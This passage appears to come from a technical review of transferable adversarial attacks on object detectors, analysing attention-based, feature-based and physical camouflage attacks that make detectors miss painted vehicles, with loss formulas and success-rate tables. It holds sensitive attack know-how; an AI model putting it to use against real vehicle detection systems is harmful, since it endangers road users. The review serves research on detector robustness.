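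The Mask R-CNN result fits the hypothesis especially poorly. Mask R-CNN is closely related to Faster R-CNN, and Chen and colleagues list the same ResNeXt-101 backbone for both, yet YOLOv3, which has a different backbone and head, is a much better surrogate for attacking Faster R-CNN. Perhaps the mapping method works better on some networks, in which case the map depends on the model. Iwana and colleagues, for instance, found very sparse maps on InceptionV3 but not on three other classifiers.

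The attack transfers unusually well from RetinaNet to YOLOv3, which falls to 6.1, far below any other target. With Mask R-CNN as the surrogate, YOLOv3 falls only to 24.2. Image size may explain part of this difference, because Chen and colleagues used a long side of 416 pixels for YOLOv3 and RetinaNet but 448 for Mask R-CNN, so only the perturbation from Mask R-CNN had to remain effective after resizing.

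*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) raises a more basic objection to LRP itself. In tests on image classifiers, maps made with the rule for non-negative layers hardly depended on the later layers, which make the final decision. On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical.

A toy network with two units per layer shows why. Each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to that unit's neighbour. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer and 0.504 to 0.496 after three. If it starts on the right, the split after three layers is 0.496 to 0.504, so the two maps are nearly the same although they began with opposite outputs. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices generally behave like this, under conditions that fully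 connected layers meet.

Negative starting relevance can counteract the effect, but only if the total is zero. With 0.24 on the left and −0.24 on the right, the part that doesn't depend on where the relevance started cancels out, and the remainder still has opposite signs on the two sides. In the earlier example, RAD's starting values were 0.33 for the two chosen outputs together and −0.225 for the other one. If the positive relevance starts on the left and the negative on the right, the toy network ends up with 0.055 and 0.050, which are again too similar to show much about where each began. RAD's extension to many boxes may therefore have reintroduced part of a problem that Iwana and colleagues' balanced version avoids.

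This argument is by analogy, since Sixt and colleagues did not test detectors. They also found that the effect is slower in convolutional layers, where it is partly confined to each location, so a detector's map can still show roughly where an object is. But similar maps in different detectors might reflect the photograph's edges and textures more than a shared way of recognising objects. RAD could then transfer because it disrupts low-level features that every detector needs. One test would be whether the attack transfers just as well when the surrogate's last layers are randomised while computing the map. Another would use DeepLIFT, the only modified method Sixt and colleagues examined that did not have the problem.

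None of the nine detectors Chen and colleagues tested is a transformer, so their results cannot establish whether transformer detectors share the relevance map. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) lists RAD among attacks that tend to rely on a surrogate similar to the target.

### Segmentation and the AOCO dataset

Chen and colleagues also tested instance segmentation, which marks the exact pixels of each object. They computed the attack on Mask R-CNN's detections and measured the accuracy of the outlines. Segmentation mAP fell from 38.0 to 1.2 for Mask R-CNN, from 39.4 to 11.1 for Cascade Mask R-CNN and from 40.8 to 11.8 for Hybrid Task Cascade.

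These figures are hard to reconcile with the detection results. With the same surrogate, Cascade Mask R-CNN's detection mAP fell by 28%, from 45.7 to 33.1, while its segmentation mAP fell by 72%. Such models draw each outline inside a detected box, so the outlines could fail while the boxes stay accurate. But even at an IoU of 0.5, where a rough outline is enough, the segmentation score fell from 61.3 to 17.9. Either outlines are far easier to disrupt than boxes, or the two tests differed in some setting.

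Chen and colleagues used these attacks to make a dataset called Adversarial Objects in Context (AOCO). It contains two altered versions of the 5,000 COCO validation images, one computed on YOLOv3 for testing detection and one computed on Mask R-CNN for testing segmentation. They propose it as a quick test of robustness and as training data for more robust models. A developer can use it to test a detector without computing any attack.

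However, a fixed set of images has drawbacks as a benchmark. YOLOv3 scores 0.7 on AOCO because the attack was built on it, so its score cannot be compared with those of other detectors. Unless developers also test their detector on clean images of the same reduced size, they will mistake the effect of shrinking for the effect of the attack. A detector trained on AOCO may learn to resist these perturbations but remain vulnerable to new ones, and it would also have seen the photographs that researchers normally reserve for validation. *Natural Adversarial Objects* avoids dependence on a particular attack by collecting 7,934 unaltered photographs that detectors misclassify with high confidence, but it measures a different kind of robustness.

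AOCO seems to have had little influence on later work. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection*, for example, compares detectors by computing new attacks on several surrogates.

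## Moving a detector's attention from the object to the background

RAD breaks up the surrogate's attention map but doesn't control where the attention goes. *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) weakens the map on the object and strengthens it on the background. It also replaces the bounded perturbation with a camouflage pattern on a 3D vehicle. The journal version, *Boosting transferability of physical attack against detectors by redistributing separable attention* (2023), adds a scalable mask and physical tests. The details and results below come from the 2022 paper, which takes its mask directly from the rendered vehicle and tests the attack only in simulation.

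### From a painted vehicle to a heat map

The 3D vehicle's surface consists of many small triangles. Zhang and colleagues select some of them, fill them with random colours and render the vehicle from a chosen viewpoint. The renderer leaves everything around the vehicle white, so it is easy to derive a mask with ones on the vehicle and zeros elsewhere. The attack uses this mask to paste the vehicle into a scene from CARLA, a driving simulator, and later to separate attention on the vehicle from attention on the background. The renderer is differentiable, so the attack can optimise the triangles' colours.

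The attention map comes from Grad-CAM, a method designed for image classifiers. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a grid of activations. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the chosen score y depends on each activation, averages these gradients over the whole grid to get one weight per channel, and adds up the weighted channels:

wₖ = average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all positions

map = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ)

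Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their activations are 2 and 3, the map's value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. Where the activations are 1 and 4, the sum is −0.3, so the map's value is zero.

Grad-CAM needs a single score, so Zhang and colleagues must choose one of the detector's candidate boxes. For one-stage detectors, they add each candidate's objectness to its class probability and take the highest sum. This can select a different box from the one the detector ranks first. A candidate with an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.3 has a higher sum than one with 0.55 and 0.6 (1.2 against 1.15), but YOLO multiplies the two values and would rank the second candidate higher (0.33 against 0.27). RetinaNet has no objectness score, so they presumably use the class probability alone. For two-stage detectors, they add the class probability to the box's IoU with the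 true box, which they know because they placed the vehicle themselves. They choose the candidate before NMS, since a successful attack may leave no box afterwards and so no score to trace back.

A map from a single layer can miss a small vehicle altogether, so Zhang and colleagues compute maps from several layers, resize them to match the image and add them together.

Paint on a vehicle can change attention on the road beside it, where no pixel changes, for two reasons. Convolutions near the vehicle's outline also cover part of the vehicle, and each channel weight applies to the whole grid. If new paint raises the second weight in the example from −0.2 to 0.1, the position with activations of 1 and 4 goes from 0 to 0.9, although its activations stay the same. To exploit this effect, the attack has to differentiate the map's gradients a second time, which adds computation to each update.

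The same property makes it doubtful that background attention means much. *MFA* (Wen Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticises an earlier camouflage attack for averaging gradients over each channel in this way, because the average hides differences within the channel. A gradient of 0.8 on the vehicle and −0.8 elsewhere averages to zero, so a channel that matters in both places disappears from the map. *MFA* also shows that a map based only on the class score responds rather strongly outside the object, and that adding the box's location largely corrects this. Zhang and colleagues include location for two-stage detectors through the IoU, but for YOLO they add only objectness. Some of the background attention their attack strengthens may therefore have little influence on the detection.

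### The two losses

The attack minimises the sum of a suppression loss for the object and an amplification loss for the background:

L_object = a1 · M_o + a2 · T_o / M_o

L_background = −a1 · M_b − a2 · T_b / M_b

M is the mean attention in the region, and T is the mean of its k highest values. Zhang and colleagues added the ratio T/M because a low mean can hide a few very high values. They also added printability and smoothness penalties similar to AdvPatch's.

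The following example has four object pixels and twelve background pixels, with a1 = 5, a2 = 1 and k = 1.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Object pixels | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | all 0.2 |
| Object mean | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Object ratio | 1.2 | 1 |
| Suppression loss | 4.95 | 2 |
| Background pixels | eleven at 0.1, one at 0.4 | eleven at 0.3, one at 0.9 |
| Background mean | 0.125 | 0.35 |
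| Background ratio | 3.2 | 2.57 |
| Amplification loss | −3.825 | −4.32 |
| Total | 1.125 | −2.32 |

Most of the improvement comes from the object. In the background, the higher mean lowers the loss by 1.125, but the attention is also spread more evenly, which reduces the ratio and raises the loss by 0.63. The two terms have opposite effects here because more attention anywhere in the background increases the mean, but the ratio is higher when attention is concentrated in one spot.

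On the object, the ratio can even work against the attack, because it falls from 1.2 to 1 whether all four original pixels are raised to 0.9 or set to 0.2. Only the mean pushes the attack towards weakening attention on the vehicle.

Attention removed from the vehicle also doesn't have to reappear in the background, despite the term "redistribution", because Grad-CAM has no fixed total, whereas LRP preserves total relevance. The attack could triple the background values in the example and leave the vehicle's attention at 0.75, and the detector might then still find the vehicle easily.

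### Which parts of the loss matter

Zhang and colleagues tested each loss separately with YOLOv3 as the surrogate, a1 = 5, a2 = 1 and k = 100. They also ran the combined loss with only the means (a2 = 0) and with only the ratios (a1 = 0). The table shows ASR in percent. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Loss | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | YOLOv5 | SSD | RetinaNet | Deformable DETR | Mean |
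|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression only | 76.2 | 61.7 | 29.0 | 78.4 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 62.8 |
| Amplification only | 24.2 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 88.7 | 20.0 | 71.2 | 42.3 |
| Both | 83.3 | 68.3 | 31.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 68.5 | 67.3 |
| Both, means only | 81.8 | 65.7 | 30.5 | 79.1 | 73.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 |
| Both, ratios only | 24.8 | 27.5 | 37.7 | 93.6 | 18.2 | 76.5 | 46.4 |

Suppressing attention on the vehicle accounts for most of the attack's success. Adding the background loss raises the mean ASR by only 4.5 points, although it helps more on Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and RetinaNet. On SSD and Deformable DETR, amplifying background attention alone works better than using both losses together. Measured by AP, the combination is the weakest of the three attacks on SSD, leaving an AP of 28.2, compared with 26.6 for suppression alone and 20.8 for amplification alone.

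Removing the ratios would simplify the loss to the difference between two averages and lower the mean ASR only from 67.3 to 67.1. The ratios do matter for individual targets, though. Used alone, they give the best results in the table on YOLOv5, SSD and Deformable DETR and the worst on RetinaNet.

In the ablation, amplification alone gives results very similar to those for ratios alone, probably because the ratio dominates the background loss. The images have about 370,000 pixels, most of them background with little attention, so the mean there is tiny and the ratio is large. The ablation may therefore measure the effect of creating bright spots in the background more than the effect of raising its attention generally. Running amplification with only the mean would settle this.

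Zhang and colleagues also varied the two weights and k:

- With a2 = 0, raising a1 from 1 to 5 increased ASR on Faster R-CNN from 61.3% to 81.8% and on RetinaNet from 48.0% to 73.8%. At a1 = 10, it fell back to 75.7% and 69.3%.
- With a1 = 0, raising a2 from 0.01 to 10 reduced ASR on Faster R-CNN from 35.2% to 13.5% but increased it on SSD from 77.6% to 94.1%.
- Changing k between 50 and 200, again with a1 = 0, changed ASR by less than 8 points on every target.

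When a2 is zero, a1 multiplies the entire attention loss and cannot change the balance between its parts. Under plain SGD, which Zhang and colleagues used, multiplying this loss by five has the same effect as raising the learning rate fivefold and dividing the weights of the smoothness and printability penalties by five. The gain of about 20 points on Faster R-CNN therefore came from larger steps and weaker penalties rather than from a better attack on attention.

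They also judged these settings by the results on the six target detectors. An attacker without access to the targets could not do this, so the headline scores are somewhat optimistic.

### Averaging maps over transformed copies

Like the self-ensemble methods, the attack uses altered copies of each image, which it makes by randomly flipping, shifting and scaling the original. It computes an attention map for each copy, reverses the transformation on the map so that the vehicle returns to its original position, and averages the aligned maps. Zhang and colleagues reason that a well-trained detector's attention stays on the vehicle in every copy, while stray attention in the background moves around. Averaging should therefore remove noise that is specific to the surrogate.

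Using three transformed copies instead of none raised ASR by about 20 points and lowered AP by more than 10, with a small exception for SSD. Adding a fourth copy weakened the attack on RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

As printed, their formula adds p + 1 maps but divides by p, so the "average" is too large by a factor of (p + 1)/p. The ratios in the loss stay the same, but the means grow, which has the same effect as raising a1. If the code follows the formula, a nominal a1 of 5 acts as 10 with one transformed copy, 6.67 with three and 6.25 with four. Part of the measured effect of extra copies could then come from this change in the effective a1. With no copies, the formula divides by zero, so the code must differ from it in at least that case.

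The averaging also takes more computation and memory than it might seem, because the batch grows with the number of versions of each scene. With two scenes and four versions of each, the detector processes eight images instead of two. Zhang and colleagues write that the averaging needs no extra forward propagation, which is true in the sense that all copies go through the detector in one batch.

The explanation based on noise applies only to the ratios. Suppose two background positions have attention of 0.8 and 0 in one copy and, after alignment, 0 and 0.8 in another. The mean is 0.4 whether the attack averages the maps first or averages the means of the separate maps. But the ratio with k = 1 is 2 in each separate map and 1 in the averaged map, where both positions have a value of 0.4. Averaging the maps first therefore stops bright spots that move between copies from raising the ratio,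 but it doesn't change the means, apart from small errors from resizing and cropping.

Since the means account for almost all of the attack's average success, most of the benefit is probably a self-ensemble effect, which comes from training the pattern on more varied images. The transformations also vary the images more than the version of diverse input that barely helped RAD. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this explanation by using the same copies and calculating the loss separately for each map.

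### Comparison with three other losses

Zhang and colleagues compared their loss with those of three earlier attacks:

- Dual Attention Suppression (DAS), from *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), looks for connected regions of high attention on the object and tries to break them up. It also gives the pattern a natural appearance so that people pay less attention to it.
- The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA) paints the whole vehicle. It does not use attention maps but directly lowers the detector's confidence and the overlap between the predicted box and the vehicle.
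- The Attention-guided Transfer Attack (ATA) was designed for image classifiers. It uses gradients to estimate which regions a classifier relies on and disrupts them with a bounded perturbation.

They re-implemented the main loss of each attack and used the same pattern size and smoothness penalty for all four. The ASR scores below are for patterns trained on YOLOv3, and the means are again calculated from the published figures.

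| Loss | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | YOLOv5 | SSD | RetinaNet | Deformable DETR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | 35.5 | 34.5 | 28.8 | 76.7 | 26.3 | 71.7 | 45.6 |
| DAS | 36.0 | 34.7 | 20.8 | 73.4 | 29.3 | 66.8 | 43.5 |
| ATA | 53.7 | 43.0 | 9.7 | 62.8 | 53.0 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Separable attention | 83.3 | 68.3 | 31.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 68.5 | 67.3 |

The new loss leads by a wide margin on Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and RetinaNet, but only slightly on YOLOv5 and SSD. FCA, which does not use attention, is slightly better on Deformable DETR. FCA also wins some comparisons that use other surrogates, such as the transfer from Faster R-CNN to RetinaNet.

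Using the same pattern size makes the comparison fairer, because a larger pattern hides more of the vehicle. But it also means that the comparison is between loss functions rather than complete attacks. FCA loses the full coverage it is named for. DAS loses its natural texture, though its pattern may be stronger without that constraint. ATA has to produce a visible pattern to attack a detector instead of faint noise to attack a classifier.

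The shared training settings disadvantage losses with small gradients, which make little progress in at most five passes through the training images at a learning rate of 0.01. The separable-attention loss reached only 61.3% on Faster R-CNN with a1 = 1 and a2 = 0, and Zhang and colleagues report no similar search for the best scale of the other losses. They also don't make clear whether the other attacks were trained on transformed copies. If they weren't, much of the 22-point lead over FCA could come from the copies rather than the loss.

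All four attacks score highly on SSD, but this may be because SSD fails to detect a vehicle with any unfamiliar pattern on it. The comparison has no random or plain-coloured control pattern to rule this out. All the detectors also trained on drone photographs and then on images from the same CARLA dataset, whereas a real target would probably have less in common with the surrogate.

Zhang and colleagues leave RAD, the closest predecessor, out of their comparison. They argue that it needs a second class to compute its map, so it doesn't suit a dataset that contains only vehicles. But RAD selects the 20 most confident outputs whatever their class, so it could probably have run on this dataset.

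They also show heat maps of Faster R-CNN in which their own pattern reduces attention on the vehicle the most. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) reports a similar shift for another camouflage. Such images prove little, since any attack that lowers the detection score can change the map.

### An independent comparison

In *PhyCamo* (2025), Ximin Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the separable-attention loss as a baseline for their own attack. Unlike the 2022 experiments, theirs used the DAS dataset and, for this loss, a fully painted vehicle. The ASR scores below use YOLOv3 as the surrogate and include calculated means for the five targets. ACTIVE is a 2023 attack that lowers detection scores across all valid classes.

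| Loss | RetinaNet | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | Deformable DETR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 26.7 | 3.3 | 54.9 | 49.3 | 30.0 | 32.8 |
| FCA | 35.3 | 6.7 | 67.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 41.7 |
| ACTIVE | 68.7 | 55.3 | 74.5 | 68.7 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| Separable attention | 66.0 | 56.7 | 74.9 | 66.7 | 88.3 | 70.5 |
| PhyCamo | 71.0 | 77.6 | 77.8 | 69.1 | 83.8 | 75.9 |

This is better evidence for the loss than the original comparison, because the researchers had no reason to favour it. The loss again clearly beats DAS and FCA but is barely ahead of ACTIVE, which attacks scores and uses no attention map. PhyCamo beats the loss in 21 of 24 combinations of surrogate and detector. Two of the three exceptions are on Deformable DETR, where FCA did better than separable attention in the 2022 paper.

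PhyCamo also borrows the earlier attack's method of transforming the images and then reversing the transformation, but it applies the reversal to the detector's internal features instead of an attention map. Its loss is meant to make the features of the painted vehicle resemble those of an empty road and differ from those of the unpainted vehicle. The printed formula has the wrong sign, so minimising it would do the opposite. The code presumably uses the correct sign.

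In physical tests with a 1:64 model car, the separable-attention pattern trained on YOLOv3 reached an ASR of 68.4% on Faster R-CNN and 72.2% on Mask R-CNN. FCA reached 48.8% and 55.7%, and PhyCamo 75.1% and 80.1%. On YOLOv3, separable attention fell from 86.7% in simulation to 50.8% on the model car, about the same as FCA, so it outperformed FCA in the physical tests only on the detectors it wasn't trained on.

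Baseline scores vary greatly between papers. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, DAS's ASR on Faster R-CNN is 36.0% in the 2022 paper, 54.9% in the PhyCamo paper and 87.0% in the tests by Wen Chen and colleagues, who painted the whole vehicle. FCA's ranges from 35.5% to 75.8%. Coverage, images and detector weights all differ, so a loss can look weak or strong depending on the setup. *PADetBench* addresses this with controlled simulations that cover 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors.

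### Later attacks with and without attention

*Generate Transferable Adversarial Physical Camouflages via Triplet Attention Suppression* (Wang, Liu et al., 2024), from the group behind DAS, disperses the model's attention for the correct class and also concentrates it for a wrong one. The paper tests this only on classifiers. In the PhyCamo experiments on detectors, the method raised the mean ASR over the same five targets only from 32.8% to 35.2%.

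*Transferable Adversarial Camouflage Attacks with Multi-layer Topology Tuning for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) combines the connected regions of DAS with attention from several layers. The paper reports physical success rates of 56.3% on Faster R-CNN, 48.5% on Mask R-CNN and 93.4% on Deformable DETR, all higher than those of the attacks it tests for comparison. The first two rates are lower than those for separable attention in PhyCamo's tests, but the test conditions differ too much to rank the two methods.

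Other recent work improves the simulation or the training but does not target the detector's attention. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), known as GCAC, adjusts how gradients from different distances and viewing angles combine. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the vehicle from photographs as a cloud of small coloured blobs whose lighting can be changed. It concentrates training on the viewpoints and lighting conditions in which the camouflage works worst. Its loss only lowers the class confidence of the box that best matches the vehicle.

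With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, R-PGA reduced the mean AP of five target detectors in CARLA from 65.1 to 7.7, according to averages calculated from the published scores. GCAC reduced it to 20.8, ACTIVE to 26.8 and FCA to 50.1. In this test, FCA lowered even YOLOv3's AP only from 52.5 to 49.8, so its poor transfer may reflect a weak reproduction.

A plain confidence loss can evidently transfer well when the rest of the attack is good enough. But Lou and colleagues did not test the separable-attention loss, so attacking attention may still help. Replacing their confidence loss with it, while keeping the same renderer and training method, would test this. Their physical tests don't settle it either, because they used a 1:24 model car and only YOLOv3, which was also the surrogate.

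## Reweighting internal features and attacking transformer detectors

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, attack image classifiers through the activations of a middle layer. They estimate how much each activation supports the correct class by averaging its gradient over randomly masked copies of the image, and use this average as the activation's weight. They then alter the image to lower the activations with positive weights and raise those with negative weights.

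Their weights come from the clean image and stay fixed during the attack, but the separable-attention loss has to differentiate the attention map's gradients at every update. Researchers have since adapted the idea to detectors, in one case without using the detector's output.

### Suppressing objects and amplifying their borders

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, Ding, Chen and colleagues argue that detector features need different treatment from classifier features. A classifier can draw on the whole image, but a detector has to locate each object, so its backbone responds most strongly at the object's position. The features also move approximately with the image when it is rotated or resized, but only for small changes. They do not measure how far classifiers share these two properties, though convolutional classifiers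 probably do to some degree.

They also argue that detectors differ most in their later parts, while many share a similar backbone, often a ResNet. An attack on the backbone's features alone does not depend on the surrogate's anchors or prediction heads.

The 2024 attack, OSFD, uses every stage of the backbone, from fine feature maps to coarse ones. It maximises this loss:

L = Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ (Fᵢⱼ(T(x′)) − k · Fᵢⱼ(x))²

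Here x is the clean image, x′ the attacked one and T a random transformation. Fᵢⱼ is activation j in stage i, which has Nᵢ activations, and k is 3. If an activation is f in the transformed attacked image and a in the clean image, the slope of its term is proportional to f − 3a. The attack therefore lowers activations that are below three times the clean value at the same position and raises those that are above it.

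Without a transformation, f starts out roughly equal to a. The slope is then proportional to −2a, so the attack lowers every positive activation and lowers the strong ones on the object most. The attack can raise activations only if the transformation moves features onto positions where the clean image had little response. The next example shifts an object one position to the right.

| | Road | Border | Object | Object | Object | Border | Road |
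|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value a | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Value f after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| f − 3a | 0 | −0.9 | −2.7 | −2 | −2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

The attack strongly lowers two of the three object activations and raises the right border, which now lies over empty road. A shift to the left would raise the left border instead. But the attack also lowers each border when the object moves the other way, and it does so with more force than it raises it (2.7 against 0.3). Ding and colleagues' explanation covers only the first iteration and does not address this. Amplification may still outweigh the lowering in later iterations, because the force on a rising activation grows as the activation does, while many networks do not allow activations below zero. The evidence for this is a set of example images in which the borders light up and extra boxes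 appear beside the objects.

The transformations have to be mild, since a large shift would move the whole object onto empty road and the attack would then strengthen it. OSFD uses three:

- It rotates the image by up to 7 degrees around a point near the centre of an object or of the image. A point 100 pixels from the axis moves by at most 12 pixels, and one 400 pixels away by at most 49.
- It enlarges the image by a factor of up to 1 + 0.8 × (box height / image height), with a cap of 1.1, and does the same for the width. A box 80 pixels high in an 800-pixel image gives 1.08. Any box above 100 pixels reaches the cap, so for most objects the "adaptive" factor is probably constant.
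- It applies what the paper calls Gaussian blur. The settings, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 6, would also fit added noise, and parts of the explanation describe noise.

OSFD takes the boxes from the dataset's labels, but an attacker could probably use the surrogate's predictions instead. *AugTrans* (Pandey, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with similar object-centred rotation and resizing. The attack reduced the mAP of the small YOLOv5 from 32.6 to 2.06 with labelled boxes and to 1.93 with predicted ones.

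### How much of OSFD's gain comes from the loss

Ding and colleagues attacked 2,000 images from PASCAL VOC, using 200 steps and a perturbation limit of 5 out of 255 levels. The comparison includes TOG, which raises the detector's training loss, and four attacks on features. NRDM moves features away from their clean values in any direction. FDA lowers activations above the average over channels and raises those below it. NAA and RPA weight features by gradients, much as Wang and colleagues do. All of these attacks use momentum and diverse input. The table shows the mean mAP of seven target detectors for each surrogate, on a scale of 0 to 100. The clean means are calculated from the published scores.

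| Attack | YOLOv3 | VFNet | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 61.7 |
| TOG | 37.3 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| NRDM | 27.2 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| FDA | 32.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 43.7 |
| NAA | 31.6 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| RPA | 29.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| OSFD with diverse input | 15.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| OSFD with its own transformations | 11.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

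The most informative comparison is between NRDM and OSFD with diverse input, because Ding and colleagues describe NRDM as the same attack with k = 1. Raising k to 3 lowers the mean by 4 to 12 points. Attacking features instead of outputs does not fully explain OSFD's advantage, since NRDM does no better than TOG on two of the four surrogates.

The object-centred transformations contribute less. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, the mean is 19.5 without any transformation, 5.8 with plain diverse input, and 3.9 with OSFD's own transformations. Generic resizing therefore accounts for 13.7 points of the 15.6-point reduction, or about 88%. Removing only the rotation raises the final score to 6.2, removing only the resizing raises it to 4.8, and removing only the blur raises it to 4.6, so any two of the three achieve most of the reduction.

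Diverse input barely helped RAD, changing the mean by 0.2 points. Its large effect here fits the design of the OSFD loss, which compares transformed features with untransformed ones, so the transformation both adds variety and determines which activations the attack raises. Ding and colleagues do not combine their transformations with NRDM or TOG, so it is unclear whether other losses would benefit as much.

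### A shared backbone matters more than a shared detector type

The individual scores for full OSFD cover several detector types. VFNet, YOLOX and FCOS are anchor-free one-stage detectors, while YOLOF uses anchors. Mask R-CNN keeps its usual two-stage head but here has a Swin transformer backbone.

| Target | Backbone | Clean | From YOLOv3 | From VFNet | From Faster R-CNN | From Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
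| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 52.1 | (0.0) | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VFNet | ResNet-50 | 66.2 | 10.7 | (0.0) | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 62.2 | 12.8 | 1.2 | (0.0) | 5.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin | 65.6 | 17.2 | 8.8 | 7.7 | (0.1) |
| YOLOF | ResNet-50 | 59.1 | 9.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 71.7 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 14.4 | 11.3 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 58.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 62.3 | 11.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

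Scores in brackets are white-box results. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, the four targets with a ResNet-50 backbone average 0.2, while the three with other kinds of backbone average 9.0. DETR is in the first group, and its transformer encoder and decoder give no visible protection once the ResNet features fail. However, this near-total transfer does not show that OSFD exploits anything specific to transformers. The results without a shared ResNet are better evidence of transfer between architectures. The attack is still strong there, reducing DETR's score to 3.2 when the surrogate is Mask R-CNN with Swin and to 11.1 when it is YOLOv3.

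These experiments probably also avoid the resizing problem that weakened earlier attacks. Ding and colleagues resize all images to 800 by 800 pixels beforehand, so a perturbation may never be resized between surrogate and target.

YOLOv3 is the weakest of the four surrogates here, although it was by far the best of the three tested with RAD. The best surrogate evidently depends on the attack, so an attacker cannot simply adopt one that worked well in another paper.

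### Several layers instead of one

The Multi-layer Feature-aware Attack (MFA) optimises camouflage for a whole vehicle. Unlike OSFD, it uses the detector's output to decide which features matter. Wen Chen and colleagues first run the surrogate, YOLOv3, on an image of the painted vehicle. After NMS, they keep the boxes that match a true object, take the product of their objectness and class scores, and calculate its gradient with respect to each activation. They use this gradient as the activation's attribution score, rather than averaging it over a channel as Grad-CAM does.

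The loss to minimise adds up the weighted activations over the chosen layers:

L = Σ over layers, Σ over positions |Δ · F|

F is an activation and Δ is its attribution score. The full attack also includes a small smoothness penalty. Taken literally, the formula pushes down both the features that support the detection and those that oppose it, although Chen and colleagues write that the loss should push the opposing features up. Suppose one activation is 2 with a score of 0.5, and another is 3 with a score of −0.2, so their contributions are 1 and −0.6. The signed sum that Wang and colleagues use for classifiers is 0.4, and an attacker can lower it by reducing the first activation or increasing the second. With absolute values the sum is 1.6, and lowering it means shrinking both activations. MFA may therefore work by erasing influential features generally instead of reversing them.

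YOLOv3 predicts boxes from three detection layers, so Chen and colleagues could attack each separately. They also attacked the layer just before each one. The scores are the mean ASR, in percent, over ten target detectors.

| Position in YOLOv3 | Layer before the detection layer | Detection layer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.07 | 79.78 |
| Middle | 75.28 | 84.06 |
| High | 63.65 | 64.88 |

Attacking all three detection layers raises the mean ASR to 91.70%. Chen and colleagues compare this with an average of 76.24% for one layer and 84.98% for two. An attacker limited to one layer would choose the middle one, which reaches 84.06% by itself. Adding the other two layers to it gains 7.6 points, about half the 15.5-point gain over the single-layer average. The extra layers probably help because YOLOv3 detects small and large objects on different layers and the vehicle appears at many distances.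 The high layer transfers worst, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it is the most specific to the surrogate.

Using both scores matters about as much as using more layers. The mean ASR is 83.92% with the class score alone and 84.64% with objectness alone.

If an attack filters the boxes before computing the gradient, it can no longer use an image to improve the pattern once the painted vehicle's confidence falls below the threshold, because no box remains. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.45 lowers the mean ASR from 91.70% to 85.70%. The separable-attention attack avoids this problem by choosing its candidate before NMS.

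In the same tests, the FCA camouflage, which lowers detection scores directly, reaches a mean ASR of 75.19%. This is well below full MFA but above MFA on the high layer alone, so a feature attack that uses the wrong layer can transfer worse than an output attack. Part of MFA's lead may come from its rendering, because Chen and colleagues improved FCA's method of fitting the painted vehicle into the photograph and did not test the two losses with the same rendering.

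MFA's ten target detectors include anchor-free ones such as FCOS (98.86%) and CornerNet (85.62%), and one with a Swin backbone (87.81%), but none from the DETR family. Chen and colleagues also stuck printed camouflage onto a 1:32 model car and photographed it 144 times. On average, the detectors found the unpainted car in 96.88% of the photographs, the car with FCA camouflage in 50.56% and the car with MFA camouflage in 32.78%.

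### Learning where to perturb

AFOG, from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, uses "attention" for something outside the detector. It learns a weight for every pixel of the perturbation while it learns the perturbation itself:

x′ = clip(x + A ⊙ P)

A ← A + α₁ · norm(∂L/∂A)

P ← P + α₂ · sign(∂L/∂P)

P is the perturbation, which starts as random noise, and A is a map of weights that all start at 1. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, α₁ and α₂ are step sizes, and "norm" rescales the gradient. Clipping keeps the total change to each pixel within 0.031, or 8 of 255 levels.

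The loss L has one part for boxes and one for classes. Each part takes the objects that the detector finds in the clean image and adds up the differences between the detector's values for the clean and the attacked image:

L = Σ [f(x, box) − f(x′, box)] + Σ [f(x, class) − f(x′, class)]

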